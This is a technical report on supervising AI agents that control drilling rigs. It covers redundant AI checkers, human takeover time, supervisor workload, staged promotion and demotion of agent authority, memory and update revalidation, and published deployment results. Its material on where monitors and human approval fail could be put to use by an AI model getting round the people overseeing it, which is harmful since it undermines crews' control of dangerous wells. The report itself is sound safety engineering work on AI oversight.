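If two agents each miss 1% of dangerous commands and their misses are unrelated, 1 in 10,000 dangerous commands will get past both. If they share 10% of their misses, the figure rises to about 11 in 10,000. Two copies of the same model reading the same faulty gauge could share far more. A different model with its own sensor data would probably share fewer, but the company would have to measure the overlap.

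A checker can be a deterministic program instead of a language model. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) places a deterministic gate between the agent and a simulated distillation column. The gate tests each proposed setting on a copy of the simulated plant before allowing it. It has no shared record that could degrade its decisions, and it always gives the same answer to the same proposal in the same state. On a real well, its weakness would be the simulator, which may contain the same wrong assumptions about the rock as the agent.

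A second AI agent can still catch problems that nobody has written a rule for, such as a plan that overlooks a warning in yesterday's drilling report. To find out how much protection it adds, the company should test it on the dangerous commands that the first agent has proposed.

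## Keeping the crew able to supervise and take over

Limits in the control system stop commands that break a known rule, but a command can obey every rule and still be wrong for the well. The driller or an engineer onshore is then usually the last person who can stop it. That person can protect the well only if they have enough time, the right information, the skill to judge what they see, and the authority to intervene.

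### What a supervisor needs

*Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) defines meaningful human control as people's ability to control a whole system, including its technology and organisation, well enough to avoid accidents, given the limits of human ability. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. It is a stricter standard than "human oversight" in the EU's AI Act, which means designing a system so that people can monitor it and step in. A stop button lets the driller step in, but the driller has meaningful control only if they can tell when to press it.

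Johnsen and Park estimate that people need two to ten minutes to understand an unexpected situation. The upper figure comes from EEMUA 191, an alarm-system guideline under which an operator can handle about six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes. The lower figure comes from the pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, a single, very experienced crew in a well-designed cockpit, who took about two minutes to decide what to do. Neither figure was measured on drillers. Under DWIS, a rig's temporary safe state is expected to last at least a few tens of seconds. Even two minutes is longer than that minimum, so Safe Mode Management may have to hold the well for several minutes.

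The information a supervisor needs can be quite basic. In *Situational awareness measurement in a simulation-based training framework*, 13 engineering students handled a simulated well control incident, and knowing facts such as the current pressure and bit depth predicted how well they dealt with the blowout. The sample was small, but a driller picks up these facts automatically while drilling by hand and can easily lose track of them while watching software drill.

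Rodica Mihai of NORCE told Havtil that the people operating a system need to see its uncertainty and its actions, while those in more supervisory roles need to understand its limitations. Mihai added that too much information harms both groups.

Crew members may not use their authority even when they all have it on paper. In the Oklahoma accident, the night crew went along with a method that made some of them uncomfortable. An agent could create similar pressure to go along if the driller has to justify every override but never an acceptance. The company can avoid this by letting the driller override first and record the reason later.

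### Three failures of oversight

The three hypothetical incidents in NORCE's 2026 paper on human oversight show how a supervisor can have all but one of these things. The readings below are illustrative additions to Havtil's outline of each incident.

A real-time drilling system acts on uncertain data. Suppose it last ran a friction test three hours ago and is drilling at full pace because it estimates that friction is low. The driller's screen shows the pace and a normal pump pressure, so nothing looks wrong. But cuttings have been building up since the test, and by the time the pressure rises, the hole is nearly blocked. The driller had the skill and authority to slow down but did not know how weak the estimate was. Displaying the age of the test and the range of plausible friction next to the chosen pace would have made that weakness visible much earlier.

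In the managed pressure drilling incident, an AI-based controller runs the choke and an operator supervises. Suppose a small influx pushes extra fluid out through the choke. That would normally raise the surface pressure, so the controller opens the choke from 30% to 40% to keep the pressure on target. The operator sees a flat pressure line, which looks like good control, while the influx continues. The choke position and the difference between flow in and flow out both show signs of the influx, so the display should plot them beside the pressure and give the controller's reason for each correction. A separate kick-detection program might also detect the influx, but if the screen showed only each program's own status, the operator would have to spot the disagreement.

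The language-model planning tool can introduce an error days before any alarm could alert the crew. Suppose it writes a plan for pulling pipe using the mud density from a report on a neighbouring well. The plan is clearly written and has all the expected headings, so the reviewers approve it. They have plenty of time to check it, but they don't understand that the tool can produce a plausible number from the wrong source. A link from each number to its original record would expose the error, as would an ordinary program that recalculates the pressures from the well's own data. Reviewers could also write down their own estimates of the critical numbers before opening the plan.

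### The leftover problem

Companies tend to automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to people, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel named the leftover principle. Teigen and Dørum of Havtil apply it to drilling in *Designing for human performance is key to ensure AI deployments are safe* (2024). Some leftover tasks are small chores that cost too much to automate, such as entering an offset by hand because two systems don't exchange data. Others are too complex or rare to automate, such as handling unexpected conditions in the hole. Teigen and Dørum argue that this mixture gives the driller too little meaningful work to maintain the skills and the mental picture needed to take over at any moment.

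Lost practice can cancel out the benefit of a good agent, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a driller frees catching pipe 20 times a year. Eighteen cases are easy, and the driller fails in 1% of them. Two are hard, and the driller fails in 10% of those. That makes 0.38 failures a year. An agent then takes over the easy cases and never fails, but the driller loses 90% of the practice. If the driller's failure rate in the hard cases rises to 30% as a result, the rig will have 0.6 failures a year, more than before.

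Nobody has measured how fast drillers lose this skill, so the real effect could be much smaller. The usual remedy is more training. Johnsen and Park cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators need more training as automation increases because they intervene so rarely. A company could schedule manual drilling in sections with a wide pressure margin and rehearse the hard cases on a simulator. Teigen and Dørum also want the system to adjust how tasks are divided between driller and machine as conditions change.

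Refresher training is for people who have already learned a skill, such as experienced drillers who may get rusty once they stop freeing pipe by hand. New drillers may never learn how. JPT's *The SME Paradox*, a commentary by the chair of SPE's data science section, warns that AI is putting entry-level training and the development of judgement at risk.

### What experiments have found

The best-known hypothesis about takeover, the lumberjack effect, is that the more a machine does, the better routine performance becomes and the worse people do when the machine fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested it with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of the students, the software only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether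 the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts by itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve.

Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a missed conflict, but there was no significant difference in how many they caught. A rig lowering pipe at half a metre per second would lower it another six metres in that time. The delay matters a great deal near an obstruction but very little during a slow change in mud density.

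Workload had a larger effect on whether students caught the miss at all. They rated their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes. When a student's rating was one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to catch the next miss. This estimate comes from a logistic model, so it is best read as a change in odds. Someone who normally catches 80% of misses would catch about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue made students 1.4 times less likely to catch a miss.

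Students caught more misses when they trusted the automation more than usual, although an earlier study by the same group had found that rising trust slowed them down. A company therefore can't assume that a driller who reports high trust in an agent is relying on it too much. It has to test whether the driller notices the agent's mistakes.

These were students, and their software failed in one conflict out of five. A drilling agent should fail far less often, which would give the crew less reason to stay alert and less practice at catching errors. But professionals may do better than students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) thought the evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work was weak, and designed a test of it with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Simulators can also make people look more complacent than they are. According to Drilling Contractor's *Eye-tracking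 study shows trends in drillers’ task engagement and loads*, drillers paid less visual attention to automatic drilling in simulations but still monitored it closely on live rigs.

AI can also help people respond to faults. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) found this using a simulated formaldehyde plant. The study divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups and analysed data from 87 of them. The first group had the basic control system. The second also had alarm prioritisation, which filtered out less important alarms. The third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser that detected faults early and listed the steps for recovery.

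In two faults affecting a storage tank, the group with the adviser reacted and recovered faster than the group with only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. In the third, harder fault, the reactor's cooling failed, alarms flooded the screen, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a colleague in the field could repair it. The adviser did not significantly improve the outcome there, but with about 21 people in each of the groups that tested it, the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit. Alarm prioritisation reduced errors in that scenario (p = 0.034), but the researchers made about 30 comparisons between the two groups being compared, so one or two results that strong would be likely by chance.

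The adviser's benefit was therefore clearest in the cases people found easier. The experiment compared advice with no advice rather than good advice with bad, so it provides little evidence about overreliance. A drilling company could test for overreliance by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and counting how many the crew rejects.

### How many rigs one person can supervise

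If a higher workload makes people miss more errors, the number of rigs per engineer affects how much authority an agent can safely have. MarineLink reports that ADNOC's engineers can take on two to three times as many rigs "while maintaining effective oversight" because the monitoring platform cuts engineering effort by 30% to 40%.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If each rig takes 60% to 70% of the previous effort, an engineer with twice as many rigs has 1.2 to 1.4 times the previous workload, and one with three times as many has 1.8 to 2.1 times. The two figures may cover different work, or engineers may have had spare time before. The announcement doesn't explain how the figures were measured. The platform could improve safety in other ways, since it reportedly shortens the response to incidents by 4 to 12 hours. Each rig also still has its own driller. But if a company justifies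 an agent's permission by saying that an onshore engineer approves its actions, the company needs to know whether the engineer will have time to do so.

Suppose each rig needs a decision from the engineer once every four hours on average, at random times, and each decision takes ten minutes. The standard formula for such a queue is

average wait = *ρ* · *S* / (2 · (1 − *ρ*))

where *ρ* is the share of time the engineer spends on these decisions and *S* is the time per decision. *ρ* is also the chance that a new request finds the engineer busy.

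| Rigs per engineer | Chance that the engineer is busy | Average wait | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 1 minute | 11 minutes |
| 8 | 33% | 2.5 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 12 | 50% | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |

Going from four rigs to twelve makes the average wait for the engineer five times as long. If a rig can hold safely for 12 minutes while it waits for the engineer's approval, the average wait is short enough with four rigs but too long with twelve. The company should plan for long waits rather than the average, because requests can arrive together. If a shared data link failed on all twelve rigs at once, the last rig would wait 110 minutes before the engineer started on it.

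The company could reduce the number of rigs each engineer supervises, let the driller on each rig approve the action instead, or restrict the agent to actions that can wait. Removing the approval step would give the agent more authority without any new evidence that it is safe, though the company will be tempted to do so because the engineer has become a bottleneck. A simple precaution is to write the maximum number of rigs per supervisor into the permission, so that adding a rig triggers a review.

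### A misread test at Macondo

Human approval can fail even when several qualified people have time to discuss the decision. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and ran a negative pressure test to check that the well was sealed. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, the test gave two contradictory readings. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi (about 97 bar), while the kill line, a separate pipe connected to the same well, showed no flow. In a sealed well, the drill-pipe pressure should have stayed at zero after the crew released it.

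The people on the rig discussed the pressure and accepted an explanation called the "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up was supposedly pressing on the fluid below. They declared the test a success based on the kill line result, and the crew kept replacing heavy mud with seawater. Oil and gas entered the well, and the blowout and explosions killed 11 people.

The crew had the warning on a gauge and the authority to stop, but the commission found that neither BP nor the drilling contractor, Transocean, had an internal procedure for interpreting the test or had formally trained its staff to do so. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) notes that CSB later criticised the wider neglect of human factors in safety management and hazard assessment.

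An AI agent might have helped by flagging that the two readings were inconsistent. It might also have made things worse, because a language model could have proposed the bladder theory itself and made it sound convincing. It is therefore not enough to require that a person decide whether a barrier test passes. The company should also set the pass criterion beforehand, for example that unexplained pressure on either line is a failure, and require someone outside the rig team to agree before anyone explains a reading away.

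How much protection approval adds depends on the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch:

errors that get through = *p* · (1 − *c*)

If an agent is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 0.8% of its decisions are still uncaught errors, so approval reduces errors only by a factor of 2.5. For a tenfold reduction, reviewers would have to catch 90% of the errors. ExxonMobil's adviser for oilfield engineers depends on the same kind of check. A company can estimate the share its reviewers catch by planting errors, but it needs a fair number of them. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

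### Whether people should be the last barrier

Johnsen and Park say designers should protect the principle of human control over safety-critical operations. One reason is that AI performs poorly in situations its training data did not cover, which are common in drilling. Teigen and Dørum report that Havtil expects the petroleum industry to keep people in the loop for the foreseeable future. At Macondo, a person could have prevented the blowout by insisting on treating the pressure as a sign of failure.

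Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), three safety specialists at Equinor, are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, they criticise risk plans for relying too heavily on people as "the ultimate barrier" and assuming that oversight is possible and feasible. The easiest way to close a gap in a risk assessment is to write "the operator will monitor the system", which has no consequences until the operator fails.

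Ringstad and colleagues would assess AI within the barrier system that oil companies already use, without removing people. This system separates technical barriers, such as an automatic shutdown, from operational ones, which are safety-critical tasks that people perform. An AI system can act as a technical barrier, monitor the condition of other barriers, or help a person carry out a critical task. It can also weaken that person's performance through overreliance or loss of skill. Ringstad and colleagues describe the method's building blocks and say that practical tools still need work.

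Johnsen and Park disagree with Ringstad and colleagues partly about what to do when a task leaves people too little time to understand it. Johnsen and Park would redesign the system until people can control it. That works for a confusing display, but no display will let a person review a choke correction that must happen within a second. For such tasks, Ringstad and colleagues have the better argument, and the company needs a technical barrier. The hierarchy of controls, which Johnsen and Park use themselves, supports this conclusion. It ranks safety measures by effectiveness and places removing a hazard and engineering controls above procedures and training. Asking a supervisor to catch an agent's mistakes is mostly a procedure, so it ranks below a technical barrier.

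A reasonable compromise is to count a person as a barrier only for a named task, with a known warning sign and enough time to respond, and only after the crew has shown it can do the task. If the crew can't, the risk assessment should not count the person as a barrier, although a stop button is still worth keeping.

### A check based on CRIOP

CRIOP is a method for checking whether a control room or driller's cabin can handle everything from normal operation to emergencies. It dates from 1990, and the 2025 edition adds material on automation, AI and meaningful human control. Operators, designers and managers work through checklists and then scenarios together, usually in two to five days of meetings. Johnsen and colleagues list ten key questions for a quick review, and the table adapts six of them to a rig with an AI agent.

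| CRIOP topic | Question for the rig | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Which tasks does the agent leave to the driller, and how often does the driller practise them? | A task list with the date of each person's last practice |
| Responsibilities | Who may override the agent, and who supervises when that person is busy? | Names for every shift, and a maximum number of rigs per supervisor |
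| Situational awareness | Can the driller see at a glance what the agent is doing, why, and how uncertain it is? | Correct answers from drillers shown the screen without warning |
| Alarms | How many alarms arrive when the agent fails? | Alarm counts from a simulated failure, compared with EEMUA 191 |
| Usability and robustness testing | Do the actual users notice a faulty sensor or a wrong recommendation? | The share of planted errors that they catch |
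| Training | Has each crew practised taking over in the hazards identified for this well? | Times and results from simulator sessions |

The checklists mostly cover what CRIOP calls "work as imagined", the job as procedures describe it, while the scenarios cover "work as done", including shortcuts, interruptions and missing people. *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023), which draws on two drilling automation projects, also stresses that designers need to understand the work itself.

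The NORCE incidents would make good scenarios. The company could simulate the stale friction estimate, the flat pressure line and the faulty plan without telling the crew which sessions contain an error. Assessors would record when someone first noticed the problem, whether they could explain it, and when the crew regained control of the well. At least one session should take place between midnight and five in the morning, when, according to Johnsen and Park, the Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Bhopal disasters occurred. It should include the interruptions of a normal shift, such as a phone call from shore or a second alarm.

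The crew passes if it brings the well under control with some time to spare before the simulated harm occurs. If it notices the problem too late, the company should change the display or the alarms and repeat the session with a different crew, because the first crew already knows the scenario. If the crew notices in time but does the wrong thing, it needs training. If several crews fail for lack of time, the agent should not have that authority on the rig unless a technical barrier can prevent the harm without the crew's help. These sessions are best run during design, when changes cost less. In CRIOP's illustration, a change that costs $10 to $100 at the analysis stage costs $10,000 to $100,000 once the control room is in use.

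## Raising or lowering the level after field experience

A company sets an agent's first permitted level from tests, many of them in simulators. Work on real wells then provides evidence for raising or lowering it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), the level changes one skill at a time. Raising it requires evidence of competence at that skill and a person's recorded authorisation, but it drops automatically when quality falls.

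### Five stages

The table lists five stages for extending an agent's authority over one decision. Each suggested signature is for the move to the next stage.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence to collect | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on past wells | Reads the records up to each decision, then answers | Missed warnings, false alarms, cases where it declined to answer | Onshore drilling engineer |
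| Silent running | Reads live data beside the crew, who don't see its output | Disagreements with the crew, delays, behaviour when data drop out | Drilling engineer and toolpusher |
| Advisory mode | Recommends, and the driller acts | Accepted and rejected recommendations, with reasons and results | The same two and the operator's representative |
| Action on approval | Acts after the driller approves | Whether each action had the predicted effect and the crew could reverse it | The same three and a well control specialist from outside the project |
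| Closed loop inside an envelope | Acts and reports | Near misses, time spent close to limits, results of emergency drills | All four renew the permission before each new well |

Replay should measure more than whether the agent gets the right answer. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer services, recommends comparing an agent with simple rules and with the timeline of what people did. It also recommends scoring the quality of the agent's evidence, its speed, its cost and how readily it abstains.

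The old records may be wrong. At an IADC panel in August 2026, reported by Whitfield, John de Wardt cited a 2014 study that found that about 24% of the drilling data from six rigs was inaccurate, including torque and tank volumes. If an agent appears to miss a kick in a replay, someone has to check the sensors before attributing the error to the agent.

Silent running exposes problems with the live connection, such as delay. According to Drilling Contractor (2026), a delay of about 15 seconds makes it hard to respond when a tool joint, the thick connection between two lengths of pipe, catches on something. At 30 seconds, thin layers of rock can change faster than the automation reacts, and at 60 seconds most closed-loop automation is impractical. An agent with a 20-second delay might still advise on mud density, but it shouldn't be responsible for freeing a caught joint.

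An engineer should watch the hidden output during silent running, because the agent may detect a kick that the crew has missed. The engineer must then warn the crew, even though this would spoil one comparison between them and the agent.

The first two stages don't show what would have happened if the crew had followed the agent, and advisory mode shows this only for the recommendations that the crew accepts. When the agent starts to act on approval, the survey of service agents calls for a contract covering each action. For a higher pump rate, the contract could specify the conditions that must hold beforehand, the expected pressure to show the driller, the approval required, the pressure check afterwards and how to return to the old rate. The first closed-loop trial could then take place in a section with a wide pressure margin.

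The length of each stage is harder to settle. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. If a cycle were one well, the three promotions would take at least 16 wells, all of which might be uneventful. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for energy systems, more usefully requires promotion evidence to come from rare operating conditions instead of accumulated running hours. A drilling company could list these conditions in advance, such as lost telemetry, a blocked annulus and an unexplained tank gain. It could then use a simulator or test rig to create any that don't occur during a stage.

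### Moving back a stage

*HAIF* deliberately makes demotion easy. Any team member can trigger it without formal approval. A critical error also triggers it immediately, as does an error rate above the threshold for two cycles in a row or a shortage of people to check the work. The responses below apply the same principle to a rig.

| What happened | Where the decision goes | What restores the level |
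|---|---|---|
| A near miss, such as pressure almost reaching a limit | Advisory mode | An investigation, and a replay of the event after the fix |
| Many more overrides than usual | Action on approval | A review of the drillers' reasons |
| Rock, mud or depth outside the tested range | Advisory mode | Evidence from the new conditions |
| A new, moved or recalibrated sensor | Silent running | Agreement with an independent reading |
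| A new model, tool or memory | Replay, then silent running | Results at least as good as before, with no new dangerous errors |

The number of overrides should be compared with a baseline rate. For example, if drillers rejected 4% of an agent's proposals in its first months and that rate had not changed, ten or more rejections in the next 100 proposals would occur less than 1% of the time, so ten is a reasonable trigger for a review. The reasons for the rejections also matter, because a driller may reject sound advice out of habit, or may reject a proposal because of information the agent could not access.

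No rejections in 100 proposals would also be unusual, with a chance of about 2%, and may mean that the drillers have stopped checking. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject proposals or open the evidence. If they approve within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for a quarter, the agent loses permission to act unattended on that task. This rule corrects the usual argument for promotion, which counts a long run of approvals in the agent's favour even if nobody was reading the proposals.

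The same framework returns work to the next level up continuously, without a rebuild or authorisation. That suits software, but an abrupt demotion on a rig can be dangerous. If a choke agent loses its authority while the crew is circulating a kick out of the well, somebody or something must take over the choke immediately. The permission should name the replacement, which might be an ordinary pressure controller that holds the last safe target until the driller is ready. For less urgent work, the demotion can wait until the end of the current step.

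### Reassessment after an update

Changing an agent's memory or tools invalidates some of the earlier evidence about it. *A-CPES* requires revalidation after either change, because the system in use is no longer the one that people tested. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would automatically lower an agent's autonomy level if an error measure passed its threshold in repeated tests or live use. It gives a model upgrade as an example of what could cause this.

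The most informative test of an update is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine the decisions that differ. Suppose they differ on 40 of 1,000 recorded decisions, and experts prefer the new version's choice in 28 and the old version's in 12. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the update is probably an improvement overall. Someone still has to read the 12 cases that got worse. If one of them is a failure to close the well during a kick, the company should keep the old version until the developers fix the problem.

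Memory is easier to overlook because it can change without a software release. Suppose a language-model agent records that a tank gain was a harmless transfer, and nobody checks the entry. The agent may later retrieve that note and treat a real kick as another transfer. The survey of service agents warns against letting unverified incident summaries become future operating policy. On a rig, an engineer could approve each new entry before the agent uses it, or the company could freeze the memory until the well is finished. The company could also require the supplier to keep the same model version for that period.

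### What drilling deployments have measured

Most published accounts of these systems come from the companies that sell them. Halliburton (2026) announced the result on Eni's well off Indonesia. Welmer (2026), writing as chief technology officer of Sekal, described Equinor's 2025 campaign in Norway in *Drilling automation can now integrate predictive intelligence for faster decision making*. Sekal was one of the campaign's two main suppliers. The other, Halliburton, has acquired Sekal, according to JPT's *Halliburton Acquires Sekal To Expand Drilling Automation Portfolio*.

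SLB staff wrote the two conference papers on steering, which JPT summarises in *Level 3 Automation Achieved in Rotary-Steerable-System Downhole Control* and *New Papers Show Automated, Autonomous Drilling Systems Headed in Right Direction*. Figures for two other projects come from SLB's *Perenco enhances drilling efficiency with advanced automation solutions* and JPT's *Halliburton Reports Fully Automated Well Placement Offshore Guyana*.

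| Deployment | Account | Reported result | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eni, Indonesia | Halliburton | Efficiency up more than 15%; no baseline given | Not described |
| Equinor, Norway | Welmer | More consistent drilling; no overall figure | Drillers set limits, and a remote team monitored the work |
| Steerable tool, SPE 225656 | JPT | 33% fewer commands to the tool on average, in a 21-run field test | The planned curve, corrections, and when to stop curving |
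| 12-well campaign, SPE/IADC 223649 | JPT | First two wells 85% autonomous; drilling 25% faster than in advisory mode and 48% faster than the manual average | Some interventions; details not described |
| Perenco, Republic of the Congo | SLB | 97% of operations with the bit on bottom automated; drilling 19% faster | 27% of directional decisions were not independent |
| ExxonMobil, Guyana | JPT | Reservoir section drilled about 15% faster than planned; about 33% less time moving pipe in and out | Not described |

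The autonomy percentages measure different things. On the Perenco wells, software controlled 97% of the operations with the bit on bottom but made only 73% of the directional decisions independently. The earlier record of 99% at Equinor's Peregrino C platform off Brazil (SLB, 2024) is a share of the length of one 2.6-kilometre section. JPT doesn't explain what the 85% in the 12-well campaign is a share of. None of these figures measures how hard the remaining decisions were, and people may have kept the hardest ones.

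The 12-well campaign is the most useful for choosing a level because it compares three modes. If the autonomous system was 48% faster than manual drilling and 25% faster than advisory mode, then advisory mode was about 18% faster than manual drilling (1.48 / 1.25). A company that waits at the advisory stage therefore gets part of the gain. A section that took 50 hours in advisory mode would take 40 with the autonomous system. The calculation is rough, since the modes may have been used in different rock and crews usually improve during a campaign.

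The steerable tool's "Level 3" is a step on a scale for downhole automation. At level 2 the tool holds a straight line, and at level 3 it drills a curve. At level 4 it would switch between all of its modes automatically, and at level 5 it would drill the well with minimal supervision from the surface. In the field test, the tool began its turn from near vertical and moved into the curve by itself. The directional driller could still correct the curve's direction or sharpness, and switched the tool to holding a straight line after the curve.

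Directional drillers sent an average of 4.8 commands in more than 10,000 comparable manual runs, so a 33% reduction is about 1.6 fewer commands per well. That does save attention, but by the earlier formula, 21 runs without a serious failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 13%. SLB's testing before release may be more persuasive than the field runs. Engineers fed simulated sensor readings and driller commands to the tool's actual electronics and checked the responses against preset criteria. They can repeat those tests after every software change.

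Halliburton reported that on Equinor's first well in the programme, the system combined automatic steering, hydraulics and control of the rig's equipment at "the single push of a button". The release has no performance figures. Welmer adds three recent cases from the Norwegian North Sea, but only one is about automatic control. In that case, the system moved pipe in and out of a long well on the Troll field at 96% of the modelled speed limit and set a record.

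In the other two cases, people made the decisions. A driller followed an advisory screen while slowly raising the pump rate to get a steel liner through a collapsed section of hole. On another well, people noticed signs of accumulating cuttings, discussed them, and rotated the pipe faster for 15 to 20 minutes. The circulating pressure, expressed as equivalent mud density, then fell from 1.482 sg to 1.466 sg. These are good results for advisory mode, but they are not evidence for removing the driller's approval.

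Eni's well is closer to the difficult case because it had a narrow pressure margin. Halliburton reports that the system maintained well control, but not how often pressure approached a limit, whether any fluid entered the well, or how often people intervened. That information would be more useful than the 15% figure for judging how much authority the system should have.

The best evidence about an abnormal event comes from the Perenco campaign. SLB reports that the software detected a pack-off, a blockage of cuttings around the pipe, and moved the rig to a safe state without human intervention. Safe Mode Management is meant to provide this kind of response. The account shows that the response can work on a real well, but not how reliably, because SLB doesn't give the number of pack-offs, false alarms or missed events.

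### Two process plants

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has much longer experience with closed-loop AI. Operators at its Yokkaichi plant used to adjust two valves on a butadiene distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and save steam. Ordinary controllers had not managed this well. Yokogawa, an automation supplier, trained a reinforcement-learning system on a simulator of the column. Engineers reviewed the system's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain an action or see the energy benefit.

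For the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and entered the accepted settings by hand, according to Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored coverage, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). At one adjustment every 15 minutes, six months allow about 17,500 comparisons on the same column. A drilling crew can't collect evidence this way, because the hole changes as it gets deeper and the next well goes through different rock.

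The AI then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or a batch of off-specification product. It worked within fixed limits, and the plant's alarms and safety systems stayed active. A production manager recalled in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. If an operator had stopped it, the takeover would have counted against an AI that was working properly, which is another reason to record why people intervene. The calls suggest that the operators weren't sure they could use the stop button without asking.

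The companies started using a revised model in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of field testing. By 2026 the AI had been in use for more than four years, and steam consumption was about 40% lower than under manual control. If a new model does badly, the team can return to the current one or to conventional control.

Honeywell's system for the petrochemical company Borouge in Abu Dhabi is at an earlier stage and is meant to do a broader job, detecting and resolving abnormal situations across a control room. Borouge completed a proof of concept at its Ruwais plant, and *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) describes a potential efficiency gain of up to 20% and a potential 20% cut in downtime. Honeywell introduced the product, Experion Cognition, in June 2026 and planned to start selling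 it in the third quarter (Honeywell, 2026). Borouge was still planning further demonstrations and assessing whether to expand the system's use.

In several pilots, Honeywell's system predicted alarms an average of five to ten minutes ahead. Because people may need two to ten minutes to understand an unexpected situation, a warning that early could be valuable even if the software had no authority to act. To justify automatic action, Borouge would also need to know how many predictions were false and how many alarms the system missed.

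### Whether slow promotion costs safety

Keeping a good agent in advisory mode can allow incidents that closed-loop control would prevent. Software can lower pipe at the right speed on every connection, even at the end of a night shift. Welmer says that wells can tolerate an occasional pressure peak but deteriorate when the peaks recur, so this consistency may prevent some of the damage that leads to lost circulation or a kick. Suppose, for example, that closed-loop control would cut stuck-pipe incidents from four per 100 wells to two. Waiting another 50 wells to promote the agent would then result in one extra incident on average.

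Routine success is weak evidence of how an agent will handle an exceptional event that hasn't occurred. If a kick occurs in one section out of 100, a campaign of 12 wells with four sections each has about a 62% chance of finishing without one. Even if the agent drilled those wells at excellent speed, its response to a kick would remain untested. Higher speed can also reduce the safety margin. Pipe moving at 96% of a modelled limit exceeds the real limit if the model overstates it by more than about 4%.

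The first argument is convincing for frequent decisions whose effects people can see and reverse, while the second applies to emergencies and to anything that removes a barrier. A company that sets a level for each decision can act on both arguments. It can quickly raise the agent's level for routine pipe movement within a conservative speed limit and keep its authority over emergencies separate. Guerin and colleagues' mining prototype already allows this kind of split.

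A company has to stage an emergency to test whether an agent can be trusted to handle it. The team behind Safe Influx, the automated shut-in system, held a management review between its simulator tests and its trial on a full test rig, according to Drilling Contractor (2024). On the rig, a second pump simulated a kick, and the system positioned the pipe, then stopped the equipment and closed the well. Similar tests could add a faulty flow sensor, or a slow influx that is harder to recognise, until they cover the conditions in which the company wants the agent to act.

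The company should also test whether the agent stops when its goal no longer applies. *Making Agents More Consistent* does this by periodically removing the goal's value in a simulation. On a rig simulator, the crew could stop drilling to clean the hole, and the assessors would check that the agent stopped trying to increase the drilling speed.

Routine and emergency authority are partly linked, because the crew loses practice when an agent does the routine work. For its two highest autonomy levels, *A-CPES* requires periodic drills in which the company withdraws the agent and measures whether the staff on duty can take over in the time the process allows. If they can't, the agent should lose some of its routine authority, even if the agent's record is perfect.

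### The expert's changing job

At the August 2026 panel, Ryan Carroll of SLB said that people are moving from making individual decisions to shaping how automated systems behave, including how aggressive or conservative the systems should be. Peter Kowalchuk of the drill-bit company Taurex recalled that operators expected to have little need for directional drillers when rotary steerable tools arrived in the 1990s, yet operators still employ them. The steerable-tool trials support both speakers, since directional drillers sent fewer commands but still set the curve and corrected it.

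De Wardt argued that experts are needed to check the data entering a system and to judge whether its actions are realistic. They are therefore essential when deciding whether to raise an agent's level, because a drilling-speed report won't show that a tank sensor was wrong or that the rock happened to be easy to drill. Carroll also warned that a system working on one part of an operation can create risk in another. Before raising a steering agent's level, for example, the company should check whether its faster drilling leaves more cuttings than the pump controller can clear.

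Changing an agent's behaviour setting can change how much risk it takes, even if its autonomy level stays the same. If an engineer switches an agent from "conservative" to "aggressive" before a narrow-margin section, its permission in the table is still "act", but it may keep the well pressure much closer to the fracture pressure across hundreds of decisions. The company should treat the switch as an update, replay past wells at the new setting, and get the same signatures as for a promotion.

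## Assigning responsibility and satisfying regulators

The people who sign an AI agent's permission to act are not always the ones held responsible for the damage. After an accident, a regulator examines whether each company met its duties, a court may decide who compensates injured people, and the companies' contracts determine who pays for the lost well. A driller who followed the terms of the permission might face no claim, while the operator pays for the well and an injured worker sues the software vendor.

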